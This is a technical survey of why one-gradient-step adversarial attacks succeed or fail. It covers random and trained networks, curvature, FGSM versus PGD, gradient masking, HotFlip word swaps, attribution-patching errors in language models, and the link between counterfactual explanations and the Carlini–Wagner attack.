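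Gradient flow is the limit of taking many tiny steps and recomputing the gradient after each one, and it needs a weaker condition than a single step does. If the gradient's length is at least m throughout a region, following the gradient reaches the boundary within a distance of |f(x)|/m, provided the path stays inside the region. The gradient may turn because the path turns with it. Lemma 1 also has to limit how much the gradient turns, because a single step keeps its original direction.

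*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to networks with any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. The required step is still proportional to ‖x‖/√d, but the constant grows exponentially with depth. Some limit on depth is unavoidable, because the paper also proved that if the depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function and has no nearby boundary to cross. The behavior at intermediate depths remained open.

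Their version of the error bound covers a step in any direction, not only along the gradient. The error is at most the step's length times the largest change in the gradient within that distance of the input. The bound therefore applies to FGSM, whose step has Euclidean length ε√d if no component of the gradient is zero.

The upper limits on width left open the possibility that extremely wide networks are more robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, ruled this out for random networks by proving a one-step result with no upper limit on width. Earlier proofs had shown that the score is almost linear in every direction around the input, but Montanari and Wu needed this only along the gradient. Their result also covers activation functions that are not smooth. In its most general form, it shows that the probability of success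 approaches 1 as the network and the input grow, but gives no rate.

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that nearby inputs of the opposite class exist for random convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. The proof gives no method for finding these inputs. In high dimensions, if a set occupies a reasonable share of a sphere, almost every point on the sphere lies close to it. The proof uses a similar fact about the rotated versions of an input, which a random network tends to divide fairly evenly between the two classes. The guaranteed distance shrinks as the number of channels at each position grows, so the guarantee is weaker for colour photographs, which have only three.

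*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that the distance to an adversarial example shrinks as the number of input values grows, and that one gradient step is enough to reach one with a probability of at least 95%. The proof bounds the score by a constant a and shows that the gradient is at least C long and changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient therefore keeps at least two-thirds of its length, so following it for that distance changes the score by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip the sign. A more technical version of the argument handles a single step.

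This theorem requires a smooth activation function, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that it also holds for ReLUs. It also requires that the input have enough channels and that the number of channels not increase much from one layer to the next. Image classifiers usually expand three colour channels into dozens in their first layer, so they fit these conditions poorly.

### From random to trained weights

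A random network has not learned any task, so changing the sign of its output does not turn a correct answer into a mistake. The theorems also fix the input before drawing the weights, and their estimates of the score, gradient and curvature rely on cancellation between independent weights. Training adjusts the weights to the data, which removes that independence. A trained network might have a decision boundary farther from the input, or a gradient that changes direction too quickly for the linear prediction to hold. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) note in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that what holds for random networks may not hold for trained ones.

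In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) extended the one-step theorem to two-layer ReLU networks trained in the "lazy" regime, where training moves each hidden unit's weights by at most a constant divided by the square root of the network's width. A very wide network can learn this way because many tiny changes add up to a large change in its output. For inputs of length 1, Wang and colleagues prove that one gradient step of about 1/√d flips the prediction with high probability. The result holds for every set of weights close enough to the starting point, regardless of the training algorithm, so even adversarial training cannot produce a robust network if the weights stay that close.

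However, the theorem is about inputs with very many dimensions. It requires a width between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24), where d is the number of input features. For images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, the minimum is about 8.8 million hidden units and the maximum is 141 times the unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, no width meets both conditions until the input has about 3 million features. The theorem's conclusion may hold well outside these limits, since Wang and colleagues report that steps of this size fool trained two-layer networks in practice. They also found that networks became more robust when the weights were allowed to move further from their starting values, so lazy training may be a poor guide to networks whose weights change substantially.

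Vardi and colleagues study two-layer ReLU networks that gradient flow has trained until the loss approaches zero, without assuming that the weights stay near their starting values. The training examples have d features and length √d. They must be nearly perpendicular to one another, and there can be at most about d/3 of them. The sum of the examples in one class minus the sum of those in the other is a direction that, suitably scaled, flips the prediction for every training example. When the number of examples is proportional to d and they are close enough to perpendicular, the required change has length of order 1, far smaller than the examples' length of √d.

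They also construct a network that classifies the same examples correctly and resists all changes up to a fixed fraction of √d. Fragility is therefore avoidable on this data, but training by gradient flow still produces a fragile network. This is stronger evidence about training than the lazy result, but it is not a theorem about a single gradient step, because the direction comes from the training data rather than from the gradient at the input. The guarantee also covers only the training examples.

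### How curvature changes the distance

When the gradient does change along the step, the direction of the change matters. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, analyse the simplest case, in which the loss near an input is exactly quadratic. Let h be the gradient of the loss and c the amount by which the loss must rise for the input to change class. Let ν be the greatest upward curvature in any direction, and u the unit vector in that direction. If ν is positive, the length r of the smallest Euclidean change that crosses the boundary satisfies

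(‖h‖/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖h‖²) − 1) ≤ r ≤ (|h·u|/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/(h·u)²) − 1).

The lower bound holds because a step of length r can raise the loss by at most ‖h‖r + νr²/2, the increase when the steepest slope and the greatest curvature lie in the same direction. Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives the formula. The upper bound is the distance to the boundary along u, and the shortest distance to the boundary can't be greater than that. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along u. As ν approaches zero, the lower bound approaches the linear estimate c/‖h‖.

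Suppose the gradient has length 1 and the loss must rise by 1, so the linear prediction is a step of length 1. If the curvature along the gradient is κ, a step of length t raises the loss by t + κt²/2.

| Curvature along the gradient | Rise in loss after a step of 1 | Where the line crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| −0.6 | 0.7 | never |

With a curvature of 4, the step crosses the boundary but is twice as long as necessary. With a curvature of −0.6, the rise peaks at 0.83 after a step of 1.67 and then falls, so no step along the gradient reaches the boundary. In this example, the line never crosses if the curvature is below −0.5. (The theorem assumes that ν is zero or positive, so it doesn't cover a loss that curves downward in every direction.)

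The applicant's income example is close to this limit. The gain in her score, 2t − t², peaks at 1, and she needs 0.9. If she needed more than 1, no amount of extra income would be enough, even if she recomputed the gradient after each step.

The input may still cross the boundary in another direction. Suppose the curvature is −0.6 along the gradient but 4 in a perpendicular direction. The linear prediction is that a perpendicular step has no effect on the loss, but a step of length t raises it by 2t², so the input crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.71. Moving in a combination of the two directions can reduce this distance to 0.67.

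The bounds apply to the loss, which is curved even when the score is linear. If a correctly classified input has a score of 3 and the score has a slope of 1, the boundary is exactly 3 away. The cross-entropy loss at that input is 0.049 and must rise to log 2, or 0.693, at the boundary, but its slope is only 0.047. A linear approximation of the loss therefore puts the boundary 13.6 away, and a quadratic one puts it 4.4 away. So curvature in the loss doesn't show that the score is nonlinear or that a prediction based on the score would fail.

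Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that low curvature makes a classifier more robust, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier hypothesized that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The two claims are compatible, because removing upward curvature moves the boundary further from the input if the loss and gradient there stay the same, but a perfectly linear classifier can still have a nearby boundary.

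### Activation regions

The curvature of the score at a single point gives almost no information about a ReLU network, because it is zero within each activation region, the set of inputs that turn the same ReLUs on. Within a region, active units pass their input on unchanged and inactive units output zero, so each layer is a fixed linear function. Daniely and Schacham write the gradient as the product of the layers' weight matrices, with the entries for inactive units set to zero. This product is constant throughout the region, so the first-order approximation is exact there.

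A finite step can leave the region. Suppose a ReLU network gives an applicant the score

f(t) = −0.9 + 2t − 1.5 max(0, t − 0.3),

where t is again her extra income. The slope is 2 until t reaches 0.3, where a unit switches on and the slope drops to 0.5. At the start, the slope is 2 and the curvature is zero, so both the linear and the quadratic predictions put the boundary at 0.45. Her score there is actually −0.225, and the true crossing is at 0.9. Nothing in the gradient or curvature at the starting point reveals that a unit will switch at 0.3.

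Lemma 1 still applies because it compares gradients across a finite distance. The slope changes by 75%, so the error bound is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, three times the actual error of 0.225. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also estimate curvature from the change in the gradient over a finite distance. They note that the logits of a ReLU network have zero curvature only very locally.

In the random networks, a step to the boundary may pass through many activation regions. With 10,000 hidden units, a switching probability of 1.3% allows an average of 130 switches. The linear prediction remains accurate because each switch changes the gradient only slightly and the changes partly cancel. In the applicant's network, a single switch removes three-quarters of the slope. The accuracy of one step therefore depends on how much the gradient changes when units switch, not on whether the step stays where the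 score is exactly linear.

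## Measurements on trained networks: one step against many

Researchers can test the straight-line prediction on a trained network by taking the step and checking the predicted class. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using FGSM with a budget of ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The error rate rose to 99.9% for a softmax classifier, whose logits are linear in the pixels, and to 89.4% for a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. Maxout networks misclassify about 1% of unaltered digits. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong predictions was 97.6%.

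A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the altered digits. On CIFAR-10 they used ε = 0.1, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values after preprocessing, and a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images.

They also took one image of a four and plotted all ten logits as ε varied. The logits followed straight segments joined at bends, and the wrong classifications persisted over a wide range of ε. This supports the view that the network behaves almost linearly along the gradient, but it is only one image. The error rates show that a budget of 0.25 was enough to cross a boundary, but they don't test whether the boundary was at the distance the gradient predicted.

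### Many small steps within a budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) spends the same budget in many small steps. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives the standard rule, which with α for the step size is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇J(xₜ))).

The attack computes the gradient of the loss at the current point and moves every feature by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. The attack often starts from a random point within the budget, and it repeats these two steps a fixed number of times. Each repetition makes a new first-order approximation, so the attack relies on each gradient only over a distance of α.

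An invented score with two features shows why this helps. Let a and b be the changes in the two features, let the budget be 1 for each, and let

f(a, b) = −0.6 + 0.5a + 0.2b − ab.

The attacker wants a positive score. At the start both slopes are positive, so FGSM raises both features by 1. The linear prediction is a score of +0.1, but the actual score is −0.9, lower than before the attack. The term −ab, which the gradient at the start doesn't capture, has outweighed the predicted gain. PGD with α = 0.25 follows a different path:

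| Step | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.50 | +0.30 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.75 | +0.50 |

After the first step, the slope for b becomes negative, so PGD reverses direction on that feature. PGD crosses the boundary at the fourth step. The fifth step would raise a to 1.25, but the projection returns it to 1.

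Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the attacks in 2018 on a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. No pixel could change by more than 4/255. They then fine-tuned the network for 20 passes through the data on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, and attacked it again. The table gives the share of images that the network still classified correctly:

| Attack | Standard network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
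|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, largest-change version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

A normally trained ResNet-18 in the same work classifies 94.9% of unaltered images correctly. One step therefore changes roughly 60% of the standard network's correct decisions, and 20 steps change nearly all of them. After fine-tuning, the extra 19 steps lower accuracy by only about four points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, because the fine-tuned network resists attacks better, yet the simplest attack works almost as well on it as the most elaborate one.

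More recent networks show a similar dependence on the budget ε. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) fine-tuned two kinds of vision transformer, Swin and ViT, on adversarial examples. At small budgets, FGSM and seven-step PGD altered the images in similar ways, but as ε grew, their alterations diverged and FGSM became the weaker attack. Fine-tuning with FGSM instead of PGD at ε = 8/255 lowered robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) by an average of 1.39 percentage points for Swin and 1.85 for ViT. These losses are small given how much less computation FGSM needs, but the result applies to networks in adversarial training, where the two attacks differ least.

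### Measuring the error of the prediction

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the linear prediction can be wrong anywhere within the budget. Their local linearity error is

γ(ε, x) = max |J(x + δ) − J(x) − δ·∇J(x)|,

where the maximum runs over every change δ that moves no feature by more than ε. For the invented score above, the same calculation gives a maximum error of 1, at the corners of the allowed square. FGSM lands on one of those corners.

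There is no formula for the maximum in a deep network, so Qin and colleagues searched for it with 50 steps of PGD. They repeated the search throughout the adversarial training of a large CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255. The error was of order 10 when the training attack took only one or two steps, and of order 0.1 when it took four or more. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.3, so an error of order 10 makes the prediction useless, while one of order 0.1 is minor.

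These values describe the loss, so a large error doesn't show that the score is nonlinear. If a two-class score falls linearly from 10 to −10 within the budget, γ is about 10, yet FGSM still crosses the boundary. A large γ is therefore a reason to distrust the predicted size of the change, but finding out whether the direction is also wrong requires a stronger attack.

Qin and colleagues also used γ as a training penalty. They trained one network with the penalty and another with ordinary adversarial training, then attacked both with increasing strength. Under the weakest attack, the adversarially trained network was more accurate, at 56.8% against 54.2%. Under the strongest, its accuracy fell to 48.8%, below the 51.1% of the network trained with the penalty, so testing with only the weak attack would have given the wrong ranking.

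Measurements at one perturbation budget can also fail to predict how a model behaves at a larger one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded the loss of two adversarially trained models along 20 PGD steps at ε = 0.1. The curves were nearly identical and ended at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440. But at ε = 0.2, one model kept 68.24% accuracy and the other 8.35%.

### When the gradient points the wrong way

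A network has masked gradients when adversarial examples exist near an input but following the gradients doesn't lead to them. Qin and colleagues call this gradient obfuscation. It can happen because a very confident network has vanishingly small gradients, or because the loss surface is so uneven that the slope at the input is a poor predictor of the loss a short distance away. In either case, a gradient attack fails and the network looks more robust than it is.

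Adversarial training with FGSM can unintentionally produce masked gradients, a result researchers call catastrophic overfitting. According to *SORA* (2026), accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to zero within a few passes through the training data, while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) compares one-step and many-step attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. A network trained with FGSM classified 78.4% of images correctly under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts. A network trained with seven-step PGD scored 50.1% under FGSM and 43.9% under the same PGD attack. Tested only with FGSM, the first network would have looked far more robust than the second, although it had no resistance to PGD. For the same reason, FGSM tests alone can't establish how much robustness Goodfellow and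 colleagues gained from adversarial training in 2014. Their maxout network's error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but FGSM was also the attack they had used in training.

Li and Yu also tracked the error of the linear prediction during training. In the FGSM run, the error jumped when accuracy under PGD collapsed. It stayed negligible throughout the run with TRADES, which trains with a multi-step attack. They argue that on a highly curved loss surface, the full step ε is no longer the most damaging distance along the FGSM direction. FGSM training uses only the end point of that step, so the network can learn to classify that point correctly while the loss stays high closer to the original image.

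The timing alone doesn't show that nonlinearity causes the collapse, but penalising nonlinearity does help. Li and Yu added the linearity error to the training loss and kept a one-step attack. The resulting network scored 55.4% under FGSM and 49.6% under PGD. Training took 1.5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 5.4 minutes for seven-step PGD.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identified an earlier warning sign of catastrophic overfitting. For some training images, the FGSM step lowers the loss instead of raising it, as it did for the invented score. A few such examples appear before the collapse, and a penalty that discourages them prevented the collapse with little extra computation.

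The simplest remedy, adding random noise to the image before the FGSM step, is not fully reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained three networks this way, differing only in their random seed, and one of them collapsed. The collapse coincided with sharp changes in how the gradient is distributed over the pixels. The other two networks reached 49.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's 2020 ensemble of attacks. The same recipe with a different one-step attack, which doesn't move every pixel equally, reached 49.62%.

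### Curvature around real images

The network's curvature explains much of the gap between one step and many. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the curvature at 100 test images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the curvature has 3,072 principal directions. In the standard network, only a few of these directions were strongly curved. Adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature.

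Plots of slices through the input space agree with this. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews such plots and shows that the boundary around one image can look flat in one slice and highly curved in another. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary is usually far from the image.

The few strongly curved directions matter because the gradient tends to point partly along one of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature over 1,000 images. The cosine averaged 0.43 in the standard network, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The linear prediction is therefore less reliable for a step along the gradient than for a step in a typical direction.

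After fine-tuning, the cosine rose to 0.90. A nearly linear score would produce the same result, so the rise is not necessarily a step backwards. For a two-class score that is exactly linear, all the curvature of the cross-entropy loss lies along the gradient, and the cosine is 1. The curvature that remains after fine-tuning may come mostly from the loss function itself.

To test whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it, they trained networks with a curvature penalty and no adversarial examples. Under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, twice the earlier budget, a normally trained ResNet-18 had 0.0% accuracy, compared with 36.3% for one trained with the penalty and 43.7% for one trained adversarially. Reducing curvature therefore gave most of the benefit of adversarial training. The result has held up reasonably well under stronger attacks. Qin and colleagues later measured 37.6%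 for a larger network trained with the penalty and 44.5% for one trained adversarially.

Curvature has no fixed relation to a model's ordinary accuracy. In *The Curvature Rate λ*, Poschl (2025) measured how fast successive derivatives with respect to the input grow. This rate is higher when the output varies more sharply. Among 40 small networks trained on a simple two-dimensional problem with clean labels, the rate did not correlate significantly with test error. With 30% of the labels wrong, it rose by about 40% after test error had stopped improving. On MNIST, however, more label noise lowered it. The networks were small, and the experiments concerned accuracy and calibration rather than attacks.

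### Slopes in ImageNet models

The other quantity that determines the outcome is the slope of the loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by adding up the absolute slopes over all pixel values. The sum averaged 3,892 for a standard Swin Transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained Swin of the same size, about a hundredth as much.

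If the slopes refer to pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the first-order estimate of the largest loss increase within a budget of 4/255 is 61 for the standard model and 0.6 for the robust one. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.9. Under AutoAttack at this budget, the standard model classified 0% of images correctly and the robust model 56.16%.

A small gradient can make an attack fail on an image that is still vulnerable, as their figures for a standard ResNet-50 show. Ten-step PGD failed on about 25 images (0.25%). The sum of slopes averaged 0.030 on those images, compared with 3,021 on the images where PGD succeeded. Yet AutoAttack, which combines several losses and includes attacks that don't use gradients, succeeded on every image.

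Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then reduced the slopes by penalising their sum during training. The network trained only on unaltered images, yet at ε = 4/255 it kept 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training and zero for normal training. Training with the penalty took about 60% of the computation of adversarial training. At ε = 1/255 the two methods were almost equal, with 72.04% for the penalty and 72.46% for adversarial training. Because only the training penalty changed, this experiment is better evidence than the comparison of existing models that small slopes improve robustness.

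Earlier attempts at the same idea had performed poorly on ImageNet, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute to ReLUs. They applied the penalty to a standard ResNet-50, which uses ReLUs, and to a version with smooth activation functions instead. The smooth version became nearly as robust as it did with adversarial training. The ReLU version lost much of its accuracy on ordinary images and gained almost no robustness.

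### Too linear or not linear enough

The claim that networks are too linear is about steep slopes relative to the score, while the claim that linearity makes them robust is about curvature. Consider three models that give the same input a score of 3 and whose scores fall as follows when an attacker moves every feature by ε in the worst direction:

- Model A: 3 − 300ε
- Model B: 3 − 30ε
- Model C: 3 − 30ε − 27,000ε²

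Models A and B are both linear, but A crosses the boundary at ε = 0.01 and B at ε = 0.1. Model C has the same slope as B at the input, so extrapolating linearly from the gradient also puts C's boundary at 0.1, but C's score reaches zero at 0.01, as A's does.

Goodfellow and colleagues were describing models like A, in which many small slopes add up. The curvature penalty would turn C into B but leave A unchanged. Qin and colleagues cover both cases by proving that, within the budget, the loss changes by at most the amount the gradient predicts plus the local linearity error. Keeping both terms small requires shallow slopes for the first and low curvature for the second.

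One gradient step fooled the standard ResNet-18 on most images, as the linear account predicts. But PGD fooled it on many more, which would not happen if the network's score were linear.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave an example in which nonlinearity helped, the radial basis function (RBF) network. Each unit responds only to inputs near a particular point, and its response flattens out as the input moves away, which makes the score harder for an attacker to change. FGSM at ε = 0.25 still caused an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST, but the network's average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%. However, such units generalise poorly, and the network's average confidence on unaltered digits was only 60.6%.

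### Swapping a character or a word

An attacker can change a pixel by any amount, but text allows only whole substitutions. *HotFlip* (2017) nevertheless uses the gradient to choose them. It represents each position in a text as a long list with one entry for every possible character, where the character that is present has the value 1 and all the others have 0. Replacing character a with character b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The first-order estimate of the change in the loss is therefore

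slope for b − slope for a.

One forward and one backward pass give the slopes for every character at every position, and so an estimate for every possible swap. The same method works for words. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about 600,000 possible single-word swaps, and trying each one would take a separate run of the model.

The gradient's linear prediction can be unreliable for a word swap because the swap can't be made smaller. The gradient gives the effect of removing a little of one word and adding a little of another, which no actual text can do. PGD can shorten its steps until the linear prediction is reliable, but a substitution always covers the whole distance from 0 to 1.

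The search can recompute the gradient between swaps. *White-to-Black* (2019) describes how HotFlip keeps several promising sequences of flips at each stage and extends each using new gradients. Swapping words can also change the meaning, so the version in *OutFlip* (2021) requires the new word to be sufficiently similar to the old one and the same part of speech.

HotFlip found single-character changes that made a classifier err, which shows that the gradient estimate can pick out a damaging swap. Because an attacker needs only one such swap, this success is weak evidence that the other estimates were accurate. Their accuracy matters more when the aim is to rank every part of a model.

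### Estimating the effect of internal swaps

Researchers who study how language models work face that problem when they try to find which internal components produce a certain behaviour, such as recalling a fact. The usual test, activation patching, uses two prompts that differ in one important detail. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's output (its activation) with its output on the other prompt, and measures how the model's answer changes. This takes a separate run for each component.

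Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced an estimate that takes less computation, needing only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components together. If δ is the difference between a component's two activations, the estimate is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that activation, times δ. This is the same first-order approximation, applied inside the network instead of at its input. The second prompt determines both the size and the direction of the step, so the researcher can't choose a δ for which the approximation is good.

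Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways attribution patching can miss important components. First, the two activations may lie in regions where the network responds differently, so the slope at the first is a poor guide to the network's response at the second. Second, the slopes along different routes from a component may cancel. Suppose a component affects the answer by two routes, and a swap of size t adds t by one route and −t + t² by the other. The slopes cancel at t = 0, so the estimate is zero, but the true effect of a full swap (t = 1) is 1. Kramár and colleagues modified the method to reduce both failures and gave a way to bound the probability that important components remain undetected. Even without these changes, attribution patching outperformed the other fast methods they tested.

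Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of the error on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each task they took the five components with the largest true effects and divided the average error by the range of the true effects. The result was between 7% and 69%. They then tried adding the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. This term accounts for how the gradient starts to change along the step, and it takes one more backward pass. They also split the swap into five equal parts and applied the correction to each:

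| Model and task | Gradient only | With second-order term | In five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, who received an object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, who received an object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, who received an object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

A second-order prediction can also fail over a long step. On Pythia, the correction overshot and doubled the error, and splitting the swap into parts undid the increase. The fact-recall results are harder to explain. On Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten points along the swap, left an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the five-part correction. Both methods should approach the true effect as the parts get smaller, so such similar, large errors suggest that something other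 than coarse steps is the cause.

Most of the error came from the layers that process a component's activation, rather than from the component itself. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between the component's local curvature, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function, and the curvature of the whole network's response, which was 2 to 66 times as large. A correction that used only the local curvature gave errors of more than 750%.

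These errors can change which components a researcher identifies. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and one head in GPT-2 responds to repeated words. Its true effect in the object task ranked 7th, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also offer a warning score, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. The score is therefore useful for choosing which estimates to check, but checking them still requires doing the actual swap.

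Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that attribution patching's errors follow patterns. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Within one prompt, many components' errors had the same sign, and each component tended to err in the same way across prompts for the same task. Averaging over more prompts therefore doesn't remove the error.

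Because the error is regular, it can also be corrected. Zhang and colleagues measured a small sample of components exactly and shifted all the remaining estimates by the median error in the sample. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects on a fact-completion task by 75% to 79%. The team tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of these figures are for swapping one component at a time, and accurate estimates of separate effects don't guarantee a correct prediction for several components swapped together.

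## Counterfactual searches and attacks compared side by side

Gradient searches for counterfactual explanations and gradient attacks solve such similar problems that researchers can run both on the same model and compare the results. Wachter and colleagues described their search as a trade-off between reaching a target score and staying close to the original input. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, write it as finding the input x′ that minimises

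(f(x′) − s)² + λ d(x, x′).

Here s is the target score, d(x, x′) measures the distance from the original input x, and λ is the weight on that distance. With s = 0, the search targets the decision boundary, where the model gives a probability of 50%.

### Wachter's search, step by step

If d is the squared Euclidean distance, the search runs as follows:

1. Start with x′ equal to the original input.
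2. Compute the score at x′ and its input gradient there.
3. Combine two pulls on x′. One follows the gradient towards the target, with a strength proportional to the missing score. The other points back to the original input, with a strength proportional to λ and to the distance already covered.
4. Move x′ a small way in the combined direction and go back to step 2, until x′ stops moving.
5. If the final score is too far from the target, lower λ and search again.

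In symbols, each pass through steps 2 to 4 adds α[2(s − f(x′))∇f(x′) − 2λ(x′ − x)] to x′, where α sets the step size. Take the loan applicant with slopes (2, −1, 2) and a score of −0.9, and let s = 0, λ = 1 and α = 0.02:

| Step | Income | Debt | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.900 |
| 1 | +£720 | −£360 | +£720 | −0.576 |
| 2 | +£1,152 | −£576 | +£1,152 | −0.382 |
| 3 | +£1,411 | −£706 | +£1,411 | −0.265 |
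| 10 | +£1,789 | −£895 | +£1,789 | −0.095 |
| Limit | +£1,800 | −£900 | +£1,800 | −0.090 |

The search settles at a score of −0.09, and the lender still refuses her. More steps would not help, because this point is the true minimum of the objective.

For a linear score with slopes w, we can solve for that minimum directly. Let m = s − f(x) be the missing score and δ the change to the input. The objective becomes (w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖₂², and setting its gradient to zero gives

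λδ = (m − w·δ) w.

So δ must be a multiple of w. Writing δ = kw and solving for k gives

δ = m w / (λ + ‖w‖₂²).

This step supplies a fraction ‖w‖₂²/(λ + ‖w‖₂²) of the missing score. The applicant's squared slopes add up to 9, so the step supplies 90% of the 0.9 she needs when λ = 1 and half of it when λ = 9. It reaches the target only in the limit as λ goes to 0. Very close to the target, closing the rest of the gap barely reduces the squared error, while moving farther still increases the distance penalty.

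One remedy is to lower λ until the shortfall is negligible. Another is to set the target past the boundary. With λ = 1 and a target of s = 0.1, the applicant's step is (0.2, −0.1, 0.2), which brings her score to exactly zero.

The 2021 preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues gives a different answer, a nonzero weight λ* = ‖w‖₂²/(‖w‖₂² − 1) at which the search supposedly hits the target exactly. For the applicant, λ* is 9/8, and putting it into the correct formula leaves her at −0.10. The preprint's algebra drops a factor of 1/λ. The version published in 2022 corrects this error and takes the limit λ → 0 instead.

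Both versions also describe a search that raises λ until the score reaches its target. But λ multiplies the distance, so raising it has the opposite effect. The instruction does fit Freiesleben's form, where the adjustable weight multiplies the prediction error and the distance has a fixed weight.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner also minimise a sum of two terms. For an image x and a class t that the attacker wants, they look for the x′ that minimises

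d(x, x′) + c · ℓ(x′),

with every pixel between 0 and 1. The penalty ℓ is the amount by which the largest rival logit exceeds the logit for t, and it is zero once t is in the lead. An optional margin κ makes the attack continue until t leads by κ, much as a target score above zero does in Wachter's search.

Cutting off pixel values outside the allowed range can disturb optimisers that rely on their previous steps. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel as (tanh v + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over v. They use Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each variable. They look for the smallest c that produces a successful attack, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps each. Because a single run can get stuck, they start from several random points near the image. They then round the resulting pixels to whole brightness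 levels.

Carlini and Wagner chose the penalty in their attack by experiment, comparing seven candidates on 1,000 random MNIST cases. Two had the same formula, except that one used softmax probabilities and the other used logits. With the tanh substitution and a randomly chosen target class, the probability version found an adversarial example in 44% of cases and the logit version in 100%. For the hardest target class, the figures were 18% and 100%.

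Their explanation fits the straight-line account of the score. Along the line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 over 1,000 test images from each of two data sets. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. In their measurements, the gradient of one probability-based penalty averaged about one-millionth at the original image and one-half at the closest adversarial example. A weight c large enough to start the search is far too large later, so distance no longer affects the search. Counterfactual searches that use probabilities have the same problem when the model confidently rejects someone.

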